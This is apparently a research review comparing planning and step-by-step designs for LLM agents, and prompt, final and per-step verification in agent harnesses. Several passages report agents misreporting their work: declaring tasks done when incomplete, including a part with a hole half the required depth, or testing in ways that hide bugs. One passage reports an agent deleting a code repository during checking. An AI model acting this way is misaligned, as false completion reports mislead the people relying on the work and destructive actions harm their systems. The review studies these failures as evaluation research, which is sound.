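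### Lookups and chains of tools

In many experiments, an agent that follows a full plan cannot change it when something goes wrong. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) lets its planning agent revise the plan. This agent writes all its tool calls at once and runs them without consulting the model again unless a call fails. After a failure, the model receives a record of what has happened so far and writes a new plan for the remaining steps. The other agent consults the model after every call. The prompts were otherwise the same, and both agents could make up to 30 calls per question.

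The tasks were roughly 3,000 questions that need facts from large databases or Wikipedia. One example is whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. An agent can plan to look up Google's headcount, find Instagram's parent, look up that company's headcount and compare the two. The plan uses a placeholder for the parent's name, as in ReWOO.

Otani and colleagues tested four models on five sets of questions, three times each. Of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the full plan was more accurate in 11 and one action at a time in 9, and the gap was less than 4 percentage points in 17. In the other three, the full plan was ahead by 15 and 17 points on two of the database sets with Gemini 3 Flash, and one action at a time was ahead by 10 points on the Wikipedia questions with Qwen3-235B. The designs differed more in how much input text they used, as the agent that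 consulted the model after every call processed between 1.3 and 4.7 times as much. Questions with longer chains of dependent calls were harder for both designs, and consulting the model after each call did not generally reduce this effect.

Otani and colleagues tested whether frequent feedback helps more when the tools are unreliable. They made the database tools reject any name that wasn't an exact match, and limited the Wikipedia search to its top result. Agents that worked one action at a time and agents that made a full plan usually lost a similar amount of accuracy. On the Wikipedia questions, GPT-5-mini coped better one action at a time, but Gemini 3 Flash lost 19 points that way and only 6.5 with a full plan. Gemini often repeated a failed call word for word. With the limited search, it made at least one identical repeat on 67% of questions when working one action at a time and on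 14% with a full plan. Getting stuck in a loop was also the characteristic failure of the original ReAct agent. Otani and colleagues conjecture that having to rewrite the whole remaining plan pushes the model to change its approach, which seems plausible.

This result depends on the harness, which checks every call for a valid result and calls the model back if there isn't one. The check misses failures that return a valid-looking result. In the example of Rosa Lindqvist's address, the same agent would have accepted "Record saved" and gone on to send the email. As in ReWOO's tests, the tools only looked things up, so no mistake could damage a record.

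The idea that a full plan can work better for tool use goes back at least to 2024, when *m&m's* (Ma, Huang and colleagues) compared the two designs on ten models. Its 882 tasks each needed one to three tools, for example one to identify a garment in a photo and another to look it up on Wikipedia. All ten models chose tools more accurately when they wrote the whole plan at once, and for nine of them the calls were also more likely to run without errors. GPT-3.5 gained the most, at 21.8 points.

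Ma and colleagues traced much of the gap to agents that stopped too early. After seeing a message that a step had succeeded, a model working step by step often declared the task finished, even though the user had asked for more. A plan helps prevent this because it already lists the remaining steps. However, the score measured agreement with a reference list of tools, not whether the user got the right result. The tasks also all followed a fixed sequence in which no tool's result determined the next tool, which is when planning ahead is easiest.

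### Why the results differ

A plan made before the agent starts is more likely to be right when the software is predictable. In the formal puzzles, the description contained every rule, so a model that reasoned well enough could work out the whole solution before acting. On a website, a form may have a default setting that nobody could learn from the first page. Shahnovsky and Dror recommend full plans for business software with rigid, uniform screens, and one action at a time for pages whose content keeps changing. The advice is reasonable, but their results don't confirm it. Their table shows success on the shopping site falling from 5.0% to 2.5% with planning, although they write that planning helped there. Their table and text also disagree about the map site, so only the totals are usable.

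A plan can use placeholders for values that the agent will learn only by acting, but placeholders don't help with decisions the model didn't foresee. For example, a plan for the address task can include the step "open the record that step 1 returns". If the search returns two customers called Rosa Lindqvist, the plan also needs a step that compares them with the form, and the model may not have included one.

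This problem comes up in nearly every task in the household game ALFWorld, because the agent often doesn't know where things are. Asked to heat a tomato and throw it away, an agent tested by Oota and colleagues had to write one plan for a tomato in the fridge and another for a tomato on the countertop. In the same experiments, agents that could revise their remaining steps after each result beat agents with a fixed plan on ALFWorld by 3.5 to 11 points for all three models. On software repair, however, revising the plan lowered success for two of the three models.

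Oota and colleagues also provide the broadest comparison between an agent that follows a fixed plan with no replanning and one that takes one action at a time with no plan. They ran every task three times. Each cell shows the average success rate with the fixed plan, followed by the rate for one action at a time.

| Benchmark | Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
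| ALFWorld (household game) | 134 | 55.6% / 44.0% | 55.0% / 53.5% | 51.5% / 11.2% |
| Mind2Web (web browsing) | 1,341 | 4.8% / 5.8% | 3.6% / 4.2% | 14.7% / 5.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 500 | 37.2% / 38.4% | 30.3% / 17.9% | 24.7% / 12.7% |
| WebArena (web browsing) | 204 | 37.2% / 45.5% | 36.4% / 33.2% | 29.0% / 31.8% |

The fixed plan scored higher in 7 of the 12 pairs, though several of the gaps are too small to mean much. The model matters at least as much as the type of task. Gemma-4-26B had the lowest score on three of the four benchmarks when it worked one action at a time, and a fixed plan raised its score by 10 to 40 points on three of the four. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest scores on software repair and WebArena without a plan, and gained nothing from one on either. Ma and colleagues also found in 2024 that a full plan had a smaller advantage with more capable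 models such as GPT-4. A plausible reason is that a weak model loses track of what it is doing from one action to the next, and a list of steps makes up for that, whereas a strong model can keep track of the goal and use what it sees.

A model can also be too weak to benefit from planning. In *HiPER* (2026), a base model completed only 8.3% of ALFWorld tasks with ReAct prompting. Its success rate fell to 2.9% when the prompt told it to plan first and then execute, possibly because it couldn't follow the more complicated instructions. After training by trial and error, the model did better with the planning prompt, by 13 points with one common training method. So a poor result for planning with one model is weak evidence of how well planning would work with a better-trained one.

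Planning doesn't have to reduce a strong model's performance, either. *Prefix Executability* (2026) tested a much newer model, GPT-5.4, on samples of tasks from two tool-use benchmarks. An agent that used its own plan to guide each action had the highest or joint-highest final success on both, at 94% and 69%. Its early steps were much less reliable than those of an agent whose plan was checked first, but this difference didn't show up in the final scores.

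## Experiments that give an agent a plan or take it away

Switching an agent from following a full plan to choosing one action at a time changes several things at once, including how often the harness calls the model. To isolate the plan's effect, researchers add, remove or rewrite the plan and keep the rest of the agent the same.

A plan might help in four ways. On a long task, it can keep the model working toward its goal after error messages and file contents have filled the context. It can put dependent steps in order, so that the agent saves Rosa Lindqvist's new address before sending an email that quotes it. It can show which steps don't depend on each other and could run at the same time, such as saving the address and attaching the form. It also gives a person something to review before the agent changes anything.

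### Measuring whether an agent follows its plan

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, an agent that repairs bugs in real software. The runs used four models and eight versions of the plan, mostly on 497 bugs from SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-agent's prompt gives it the same standard plan for every bug. The plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, edit the code, and test the edit. The agent still chooses one action at a time, and nothing forces it to follow the phases. The experiment therefore tests general instructions about how to work, rather than a plan that an agent writes for one task.

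A program labels each action with a phase. For example, it counts a new test as reproduction if the agent runs it before editing the application, and as validation if it runs afterwards. When two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, they agreed with the program almost every time. Three scores then compare the run with the plan:

- **Coverage** is the share of planned phases that occur at least once.
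- **Order** is the share of planned phases whose first occurrences are in the right sequence.
- **Fidelity** is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together, so unplanned kinds of work lower it.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores. In one run that failed to fix its bug, the agent wrote and rewrote a reproduction test before looking at the code. It covered all four phases but only three in order, so its overall score is 0.91 if it did no unplanned work. Another agent, which also failed to fix its bug, read some code, edited it and submitted the result without any tests, which gives 0.63.

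The four models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small went through the phases in order but added work of its own, such as running the project's existing tests. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but often skipped phases. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproduction on easy bugs and follow the plan more closely on hard ones. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least.

Successful runs followed the plan significantly more closely than failed runs for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not for the other two models. GPT-5 mini's failed runs followed the plan slightly more closely than its successful ones, probably because it kept to the plan on the hardest bugs. These correlations can't show whether following the plan causes success, so Liu and colleagues also changed the plan.

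### Removing, changing and repeating the plan

| Change to the standard plan | Effect on the number of bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Remove it entirely | Lower for all four models, with only small drops for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini |
| Remove the reproduction phase | Lower for all four |
| Remove the validation phase | Much lower for GPT-5 mini, slightly lower for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Run existing tests at the start and end | Slightly lower for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, more so for DeepSeek-V3 |
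| Add a summary of changes at the end | Little change, except for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Edit the code before reproducing the bug | Moderately lower for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, about the same for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Repeat the plan every five steps | Higher for all four |

Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini did almost as well without a plan because they already worked in much the way it prescribed. The two DeepSeek models mostly found the code and edited it, skipping the tests. Their performance dropped more without a plan, even though they had followed it less closely when they had one.

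Across the four models, there were 96 cases in which an agent failed to fix a bug with the plan but fixed it without the plan. Only 31 remained after Liu and colleagues repeated the standard runs to account for chance. In the cases they inspected, the plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test, and the agent then kept editing the code to make that test pass.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad plan does more harm than no plan, which the break-even calculation for plans would also suggest. One reason is that an incomplete plan can discourage useful steps. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less often with a plan that omitted reproduction than with no plan. DeepSeek-R1's results are poor evidence for the conclusion because they probably reflect the model's sensitivity to its prompt. When the plan lacked the reproduction phase, the model wrote malformed tool calls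 in 349 cases, and many runs ended early. Asking for a summary at the end caused the same problem in 413 cases, though a summary shouldn't make a bug harder to fix.

The evidence on ordering is weaker. Devstral-small often ignored the instruction to edit first and reproduced the bug anyway. DeepSeek-V3 changed its order more readily and fixed 196 bugs instead of 191, but there was no difference on the bugs where its results were stable from run to run.

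Repeating the plan is the cleanest test of whether a plan helps an agent keep track of its goal. The reminder helped every model, even though it only repeated the same text closer to the model's next decision. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs, plan compliance was 13% lower on average. That comparison covers only 31 bugs, which Liu and colleagues chose because at least one model had fixed each of them with the standard plan.

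### Plans that agents write for themselves

Oota and colleagues found that having the model write a plan and keep it in its prompt made little difference. Compared with the same agent without a plan, the success rate rose in six of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark and fell in the other six, never by more than 4.4 percentage points.

Having the harness enforce a fixed plan step by step worked better than putting a plan in the prompt in nine of the 12 combinations and equally well in one. Enforcement raised success most for Gemma-4-26B on the household game ALFWorld, from 15% to 52%, but lowered it for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on WebArena's websites, from 47% to 37%. It helped most on long tasks, especially when the harness split the job into subgoals and gave each one to a separate worker.

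The likely reason is that the other two models, like DeepSeek, often drifted from a plan that was only in the prompt. Gemma kept the plan's steps in order in 12% of its software repair runs. This measure is much rougher than the one for SWE-agent's phases. The program that judged whether a run had kept its plan agreed only modestly with two human annotators on 100 ALFWorld runs, though the annotators agreed with each other no better.

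Oota and colleagues also had a language model grade the plans from 0 to 3. The grades barely predicted success on individual ALFWorld tasks (correlations of at most 0.18). Most of the average grades were above 2.4, which left little variation to correlate with success. Still, a plan that reads well is evidently a poor predictor of the agent's success.

*Bridging Thought and Action* (2026) compares similar designs for a navigating robot, with 20 trials per task. Keeping a written plan in the agent's memory helped most on the longer tasks with open-source models. Requiring every tool call to match the plan helped further on the most demanding tasks. *AblateCell* (2026) describes an agent that reproduces and tests biology software. When one agent had to do both the planning and the work, success fell from 88.9% to 65.4% and the cost rose by 55%. That change also put both jobs in one context,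 so the original design's advantage can't be attributed to the plan alone.

Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, looked for tasks that an agent can complete only with a plan. From 381 WebArena tasks, they kept the 158 that an agent without a plan had failed in all 25 attempts, five with each of five models. They gave the agent a plan written from the first page. Depending on the models and the format of the plan, it completed between 2.5% and 10.7% of these tasks at least once in five runs. Together, all the planning setups completed 45 of the 158 tasks.

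Zambrano and colleagues attribute these successes to planning, but they did not give the unplanned agent the same number of extra attempts. An agent that solves a task 1% of the time has a 78% chance of failing 25 times in a row. The planned agents made nearly 200 attempts at each task, which at the same success rate gives an 86% chance of at least one success. Luck probably doesn't explain everything, because each setup solved a task in 30% to 85% of its runs if it solved the task at all, and rare lucky successes would mostly give 20%. But the planned agent ran at temperature 0 and the baseline at 0.4, and a lower temperature makes repeated runs more alike, so the high rates are weaker evidence against luck.

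### Running independent steps together

A plan can speed up an agent by showing which tool calls it can send together. *W&D* (2026) explains that sending several calls at once saves time because the agent reasons once instead of before every call, and waits for all the results at the same time.

To run tool calls in parallel, an agent must know which calls depend on others, and a plan can record this as a graph. In *ParaAgent* (2026), four language models label whether one tool in each pair is strongly dependent on the other, sometimes dependent on it or independent of it. A planner then writes a graph for the task, and the harness runs independent calls in parallel. *GAP* (2025) reports that a model trained to write such graphs was faster and more accurate than sequential agents, particularly on questions that need several lookups. Because that model also had special training, the comparison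 doesn't isolate the effect of the graph. The time saving needs less proof, since it follows directly from sending the calls together.

### Giving a person something to review

Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex have a plan mode, in which the agent studies the code and proposes changes before making any. Little is known about whether this improves the final software. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026), which examined plan files in open-source projects, lists their effect on outcomes as the most pressing open question.

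A plan can help a reviewer only if they read it. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed 10 software practitioners for *Waypoint*. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or clicking through. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One skipped a section that would have prevented a problem and later lost half an hour to that problem.

Felder and colleagues then built Waypoint, which lets a developer comment on individual assumptions and decisions in a plan. Sixteen developers each reviewed one plan with Waypoint and one in an ordinary plan mode, and agents implemented all 32 without further help. Every implementation passed all the tests for the requested features, but so did 16 that agents wrote without any plan. The tests were too easy to show a benefit. One implementation passed them all even though it left out the web and mobile parts of its plan.

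The plans did carry developers' requests into the code, such as keeping deleted items for 30 days. Agents fulfilled 31 of the 33 requests that Felder and colleagues could trace through Waypoint plans, and 11 of 18 in the ordinary mode. In six of the seven ordinary-mode failures, the agent skipped tests, final checks or staged delivery that were in the plan. The developers made different requests in the two modes, so this is not a controlled comparison. Review and revision took an average of 18 minutes with Waypoint and 8 minutes in the ordinary mode. Developers using Waypoint felt more ready to let the agent go ahead, but they scored no better on a quiz about the code and the plan.

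### When planning lowered the score

A written plan can improve the structure of code without making it more correct. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, had agents extend their own programs through 196 stages spread over 36 problems. They compared a prompt that simply asked for a solution with one that required a written plan first. With the plan, the share of stages at which a program passed every test, including those from earlier stages, fell for all three models:

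| Model | No plan required | Plan first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 8.2% |

The share of stages passing just the core tests rose by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. Programs written with a plan also had less of their complexity concentrated in a few overgrown functions, though their quality still declined from stage to stage. The figures without a plan come from each model's best run, which may exaggerate the loss.

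In *Review Beats Planning*, Miller (2026) divided the work on the 164 short programming problems of HumanEval+ between two models. A general reasoning model described an algorithm and its edge cases, and a smaller coding model wrote the function. Together they solved 75.6% of the problems, 2.4 percentage points less than the coding model alone. When the coding model wrote first and the reasoning model reviewed its code for bugs to fix, the pair solved 87.8%.

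| Arrangement | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Coding model alone | 78.0% |
| Reasoning model alone | 84.1% |
| Reasoning model plans, coding model writes | 75.6% |
| Coding model writes, reasoning model reviews, coding model fixes | 87.8% |

Planning led to four fewer solved problems, but Miller's breakdown lists 15 problems that planning broke and 14 that it fixed, a net loss of one. That matches the one-problem loss on HumanEval's original, less demanding tests. On either count, planning broke and fixed similar numbers of problems, so the drop is weak evidence that planning does harm.

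In seven of the 15 failures, the planner suggested a library function and the coding model used it without importing the library. In five, the approach was sound but the coding model introduced a bug when implementing it. In two, the plan added unnecessary edge cases. In the last, the plan corrected the spelling of "delimeter", which the problem had misspelled on purpose, so the function no longer matched its required form.

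Review solved 16 more problems, too many to dismiss as noise. But part of the gain comes from using the stronger model more effectively, since the reasoning model alone had already solved 84.1%. On 378 problems with much shorter descriptions, review added only 2.3 points, perhaps because the reviewer had less to check the code against.

### A first error passed down the chain

Planning failed most severely in a small pilot study, *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), which gave an 8-billion-parameter model questions that needed four linked lookups in a set of paragraphs. Of the 27 runs by agents with automatic checks, 12 followed a plan and 15 did not. Only one of the planned runs was correct, compared with 12 of the others. The planned runs also took more steps, averaging 15.6 against 10.9.

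Afoud and Wu found two causes in the records. First, the agent had 12 steps for each pass at a question, and dividing these among four subtasks left three for each. That is just enough to search, read a paragraph and answer, but not to retry after a poor search. Second, each subtask depended on the answer to the one before, so the first error spread to later subtasks.

In one question, the agent had to name the son of the navigator who explored, for England, the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The answer is Sebastian Cabot. The agent correctly found that Esparza was born in Guadalajara, Mexico. The second subtask was badly worded and led the agent to the wrong navigator, Giovanni Battista Caviglia. The third was to find the explorer of "the region" from the second, but the second had returned a person, and the agent answered James Cook. It never answered the fourth.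 Every step check passed, because each result was the right type of answer and appeared in a paragraph the agent had retrieved. The checks did not test whether the subtasks fitted together. The plan may not have been the only obstacle, though, since no version of the agent answered this question.

The 27 runs provide less evidence than 27 independent tests would, because they all use the same five questions and the model ran at temperature 0. Afoud and Wu report that repeat passes reproduced the first exactly, so the 12 correct answers without a plan are four questions, each counted three times. The number of correct answers in the ten runs of the main planned version should then be even, but the paper reports one correct answer. Even if the agent got one of the five questions right with a plan and four without, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

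Afoud and Wu say readers should draw no statistical inference from the pilot. In informal trials with larger models, they found a planner consistently helped an agent that had no checks. The two causes they identified are plausible and worth testing elsewhere, but the pilot can't show how often they occur.

### One task out of 24

A small experiment can exaggerate the benefit of planning. In *It's Not the Size*, Cho (2026) gave a small Google model, Gemma4 E2B, a harness with four stages: plan, execute, verify and recover. The model completed 20 of 24 tasks (0.833) with all four stages and 19 (0.792) without the planning stage, a difference of only one task.

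That task was to write a summary within 200 characters. The model wrote 193 characters with a plan and 248 without. The plan had restated the limit, and Cho concludes that planning helps a model respect such constraints. This is reasonable, but the model attempted the task only once under each condition, and another run might have given the opposite result. Cho also credits planning with 24.7% of the harness's total gain, which is one task out of four.

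The same experiment shows how easily a task's result can change for unrelated reasons. When Cho removed the verify and recover stages, the success rate appeared to rise to 0.909, but two tasks had no score because of errors, and one web search succeeded because it happened to avoid the search service's rate limit.

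## Success rates with checks requested, done once, or done at every step

The simplest way to get an agent to check its work is to add an instruction to the prompt, but the agent can ignore it. The strictest way is for the harness to test every action and have the agent redo the ones that fail. Prompts alone have mostly produced small gains or none. The larger gains come from harnesses that reject bad results and let the agent try again, though many of these harnesses also change other things, so the effect of the check is harder to isolate.

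### Asking the agent to check its work

In *agentic testing* (September 2026), the programmer Dan Luu compared 26 prompts for the same task, writing a Rust program that handles Zstd, a format for compressed data. One prompt gave only the task. The other 25 added an instruction, such as to use a particular testing technique, to audit the code afterwards, or to "make no mistakes". Luu ran each prompt 80 times at each of two levels of reasoning effort, using OpenAI's Codex agent with the GPT-5.6 Sol model, and measured the share of runs that passed every test in a hidden set.

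None of the prompts did much better than the rest, and the one with no added instruction scored well above average. "Make no mistakes" scored slightly higher, but Luu found no difference in how the agents behaved.

The audit instruction comes closest to checking requested only through the prompt. Agents carried out the audit in 152 of 160 runs, and in 151 they reported a problem and changed the code. On average, they did about as well as agents with no instruction, at a substantially higher cost. The audit instruction had the best score of any prompt at the higher effort level but a below-average score at medium effort. Most agents audited the code in the same context where they had written it, and often repeated the same mistake.

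The agents' tests had similar gaps. A Zstd program has to reverse the order of some of its bits between writing and reading, and agents often got this wrong. They then tested the program on data that was the same in both directions, so the faulty program passed. Another part of the format splits data into four streams, and agents tested it with four identical streams, which can't reveal a mix-up between them. One agent listed the bit order among the risky parts of the job and audited it, but still used test data that was the same in both directions.

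Luu warns against drawing strong conclusions from the ranking of the prompts. In a later version of the post, *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, he adds 40 runs per prompt on a second task, implementing the IMAP email protocol. The results were much the same.

Another developer, Krzysztof Dudek, in *AI agents say "COMPLETED" after doing 80% of the job*, reports that requests for checking sometimes did worse than nothing. He ran seven experiments on getting Claude Code to follow project-wide rules, such as asking for confirmation before any destructive action. Four of the seven changes lowered the score. The worst required the agent to reread material whenever certain patterns appeared in the code. It scored 1.4 out of 10, against a baseline of 1.82. In 18 experiments on a different prompt, mandatory self-audits made no difference or did harm. (AI Productivity's *Adding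 Verification Steps to AI Coding Agents Made Them Worse* gives the total as 29 experiments, but Dudek's own post describes 25.)

Dudek doesn't say how many runs each score is based on, and a gap of 0.4 points near the bottom of a ten-point scale could easily be chance. He recommends automatic checks that the model can't overrule, such as scripts that block a faulty code submission, but he gives no scores for them.

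Dudek also describes a request that worked. The agent had written 261 test cases for a web application and declared the list complete. When Dudek told it to cross-check, it found 117 missing scenarios, and it found more gaps after another request. These requests came after the agent had declared the work finished and, unlike a standing instruction to be careful, gave it a specification to compare the work with.

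In a much larger test, *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of adding checks to coding agents. It used seven models and about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench (jobs at the command line) and SWE-bench Verified. Each model attempted each task three times. Without added checks, the agents solved 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

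| Design | Variants | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Cost (no added checks = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 |
| Reminders during the work | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 |
| Agent sent back when it tries to finish | 8 | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | up to 1.76 |
| Separate model reviews the finished work | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 |

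Each average is based on roughly 600 runs, so the difference between a design and the baseline has a standard error of up to about 3 percentage points. The gains from a prompt instruction are too small to distinguish from chance.

Without prompting, agents ran a recognisable checking command after only 6% to 14% of the turns in which they edited files, before making another edit or finishing. When the harness sent a reminder after each edit, worded as a message from the user, agents on Terminal-Bench ran some command within two turns at least 90% of the time. These reminders are closer to per-step checking, although the agent still decides how to respond. They raised accuracy by 5.4 points on Terminal-Bench but lowered it by 0.3 points on SWE-bench.

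Some of those commands tested the wrong thing. In one run, Kimi-K2.7-Code confirmed that a document compiled but missed word substitutions that the task did not allow. In another, DeepSeek V4-Flash confirmed that a rewritten database query returned the right output but not that it ran fast enough. Checking can also cause a task to fail. Qwen3.7-Max, told to verify its work, deleted a code repository to prepare for another test. This removed the script that deployed the site, and the agent failed a task it had passed without the instruction.

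### Checking once, at the start or the end

No published study appears to test first-step checking on its own or compare it with prompt-only and per-step checking in one experiment, so the small gain calculated earlier for a first-step check is still untested.

Final checks have much better evidence. In the four review designs that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested, a second model called a critic starts with no memory of the work. It receives the task and the agent's changes, and in two of the designs it also receives a record of the whole run. It can run its own tests in the agent's workspace but can't edit the result. The agent then revises its work based on the critic's findings. The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, which costs less than most of the models whose work it reviewed.

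In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a pattern that finds dates in log lines containing an IP address. It tested the pattern and reported that it was done. The critic then tried a line with the date before the address, and the pattern missed the date. MiniMax-M2.5 fixed the pattern and passed. Without a critic, it had also run its own tests but failed the task.

Sending the agent back to check its own work generally gained less. The best version, which refused to let the agent finish and told it to keep working, gained about 6 points on each benchmark, although the harness did no testing itself. Designs that refused completion cost about 50% to 75% more than no checking, while adding a critic raised the cost by at most 25%. Extra rounds with a critic had diminishing returns. On Terminal-Bench, accuracy was 62.7% after one round, 65.6% after two and 66.1% after four.

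A critic adds both a second opinion and a second round of work. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and G, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of enforcement. Four models wrote code that produces mechanical parts, such as a flange or a stepped shaft, from written specifications. A program then checked each part's measurements against the specification. Each model attempted 13 tasks three times, for a total of 156 attempts per agent design.

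In two of the designs, the harness ran the agent's code and returned the part's measurements, but not whether they were correct. The looser of the two let the agent submit new code and declare it finished in the same message, before seeing its measurements. The stricter one accepted "done" only after the agent had seen the measurements for its final code. The looser design had a success rate of 64.1%, the same as a single attempt with no measurements. The stricter design had a success rate of 77.6% and reduced the number of wrong parts that agents declared finished from 14 to 5.

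The fall in wrong parts could be chance (p = 0.056), and wrong parts increased for one of the four models. Rodrigues and colleagues also tested two of the models under the looser rule three months after testing them under the stricter one, so a change in the models or their hosting could have contributed. The gain in success is less likely to be chance (p = 0.013).

The rule guarantees that the agent sees the measurements, but the agent can still misuse them. DeepSeek-V3.2 made a bushing, a kind of sleeve, with a hole 15 mm deep instead of the required 30 mm. The harness reported the depth, and the agent noted in its final message that the hole was half the required length, but it still declared the part done.

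Rodrigues and colleagues also tried a separate checking step, with one model acting as planner, coder and checker in turn. The checker passed only four wrong parts, but the success rate was 61.5%, no better than with a single attempt. The coder received the checker's comments instead of the raw measurements and error messages, and most of its failed attempts never produced a valid part. In the critic design that worked for Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, the coding agent could still run its own tests, which may explain part of the difference.

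### AutoDW: a check and a retry for every action

The most detailed measurement of checking after every action comes from editing Word documents. In 2026, Zhang, Ye and colleagues, in *Automating Complex Document Workflows via Stepwise and Rollback-Enabled Operation Orchestration*, introduced a harness called AutoDW, which handles each edit as follows:

1. A language model reads the user's instruction, the calls already made and the current state of the document. It writes a sub-instruction that a single call can carry out.
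2. The model picks one of 74 editing functions and fills in its arguments, the values the function needs, such as a row number. To narrow the choice, a small classifier first selects the three likeliest of eight kinds of edit.
3. The harness runs the call, reads the new state of the document and lists what changed in its text, structure, formatting, styles, tables and links.
4. A language model acting as a validator compares the changes with the sub-instruction. It returns pass or fail, a confidence between 0 and 1, and an explanation.
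5. If the validator is confident that the edit failed, the agent tries the same function with new arguments, taking the explanation into account. If that fails too, it tries a different function.

AutoDW accepts an edit unless the validator rejects it with confidence of at least 0.6, and it keeps the last attempt regardless of the verdict. This is looser than strict per-step checking, but it reduces the harm from false alarms because low-confidence rejections don't trigger needless repairs.

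In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to add the headers "Dept", "Staff" and "Age" to a table and fill in the second row. The model's first sub-instruction is to add the headers, but it chooses a function that merges cells and applies it to the top row (row 0). The harness runs the merge and lists the changes, and the validator rejects the edit because those changes don't add headers. The agent then tries merging row 1, which the validator also rejects. On the third attempt, the agent chooses the function that adds a table header, the validator accepts the result, and the agent moves on to the second row. Merging cells is a valid edit, so a harness that checked only for error messages would probably have continued with a damaged table.

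Zhang, Ye and colleagues tested AutoDW on 250 editing sessions with 1,708 instructions in total, four to eight per session. Human annotators worked out a sequence of calls that fulfils each instruction. Sessions take 34.8 calls on average and 75 at most. A language model scores an agent by comparing the agent's document with the one the annotators' calls produce. A session succeeds only if the agent carries out all the instructions in order, starting from the original document. In a separate test, the agent carries out single instructions, each starting from a correct document.

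| Design | Single instructions | Whole sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Matching instructions to function descriptions | 13.8% | 4.4% |
| Reasoning in the prompt alone | 39.9% | 25.2% |
| Up-front plan for each instruction | 64.5% | 35.2% |
| AutoDW, no retries | 71.8% | 35.6% |
| AutoDW, retries with new arguments | 76.8% | 43.6% |
| AutoDW, retries with new arguments, then a new function | 90.3% | 62.0% |
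| AutoDW, two rounds of both retries | 91.4% | 64.8% |

Choosing one action at a time beat planning up front by 7.3 percentage points on single instructions, but by only 0.4 points over whole sessions, which is one session out of 250. Letting the step-by-step agent redo failed steps helped much more, and it completed 66 more sessions with both kinds of retry than with none.

Of those 66 sessions, 20 came from retrying with new arguments and 46 from letting the agent choose a different function. The agent apparently chose the wrong function, as with the table header, more often than it used a wrong value. A second round of retries added only seven sessions.

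The retries raised session success by less than the compounding formula predicts. If instructions succeeded independently, raising the success rate on single instructions from 71.8% to 90.3% would raise session success from about 10% to about 50%. Measured session success rose from 35.6% to 62.0%. As with the chains of subtasks described earlier, failures probably cluster in the harder sessions, so fixing the failure on one instruction often leaves another one wrong.

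AutoDW used 26.5% more tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per session than the up-front plan, about 285,000 compared with 225,000. It used 56% more than its own version without retries.

These results came from DeepSeek-V3. AutoDW completed 53.6% of sessions with Qwen-Plus, 65.2% with GPT-4.1 and 67.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the weakest of the four models did much better with retries than DeepSeek-V3 did with an up-front plan.

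The versions of AutoDW differ only in how they retry, so comparing them shows the effect of retries. The system that plans up front also chooses its functions with fixed rules, while AutoDW uses a trained classifier and a language model, so the difference between their results may not come from planning alone. Zhang, Ye and colleagues didn't test AutoDW with an up-front plan, because its retries depend on planning one step at a time.

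Even so, the retry figures don't show how much the validator's judgment contributes. A fairer test would include a version that makes the same number of extra attempts without the validator's verdicts. The scoring also uses a model as judge. Zhang, Ye and colleagues report that it agreed closely with human reviewers on a sample, but if the validator and the judge miss the same errors, AutoDW would look better than it is. The retries work only because a Word document, unlike a sent email, can be restored after a bad edit.

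### ToolGate: a condition before and after each call

*ToolGate*, from January 2026, describes a harness that checks each call against written rules instead of asking a model to judge the result. The harness keeps a record of verified facts. Every tool has a precondition, which the record must satisfy before the tool can run. It also has a postcondition, which the tool's result must satisfy before the harness adds it to the record. If a result fails, the harness discards it and tries another tool.

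In one example, a user asks about today's weather in New York. The first weather tool requires a location, which the record contains, so the harness runs it. The tool reports success and returns a temperature and the word "sunny", but no humidity. The postcondition requires all three, so the harness rejects the result and leaves the record unchanged. A second tool returns all three and passes. The user never asked about humidity, though, and the first result would have been a reasonable answer. A rigid rule can raise false alarms like this one, which added only one extra call.

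On MCP-Universe, a benchmark that connects agents to real services such as maps and code repositories, the harness rejected 29.4% of calls. It blocked 17.6% before they ran, mostly because the model had invented a value, such as a file identifier, or used the wrong format. It rejected the other 11.8% after they ran, and more than half of these had reported success but returned nothing useful.

The ablation removes one check at a time. The table gives the average success rate across navigation, code repository management and financial analysis tasks.

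| Version | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 57.0% | 38.0% |
| Only the check after each call | 52.5% | 34.5% |
| Only the check before each call | 46.2% | 30.9% |
| Neither check | 37.6% | 27.2% |
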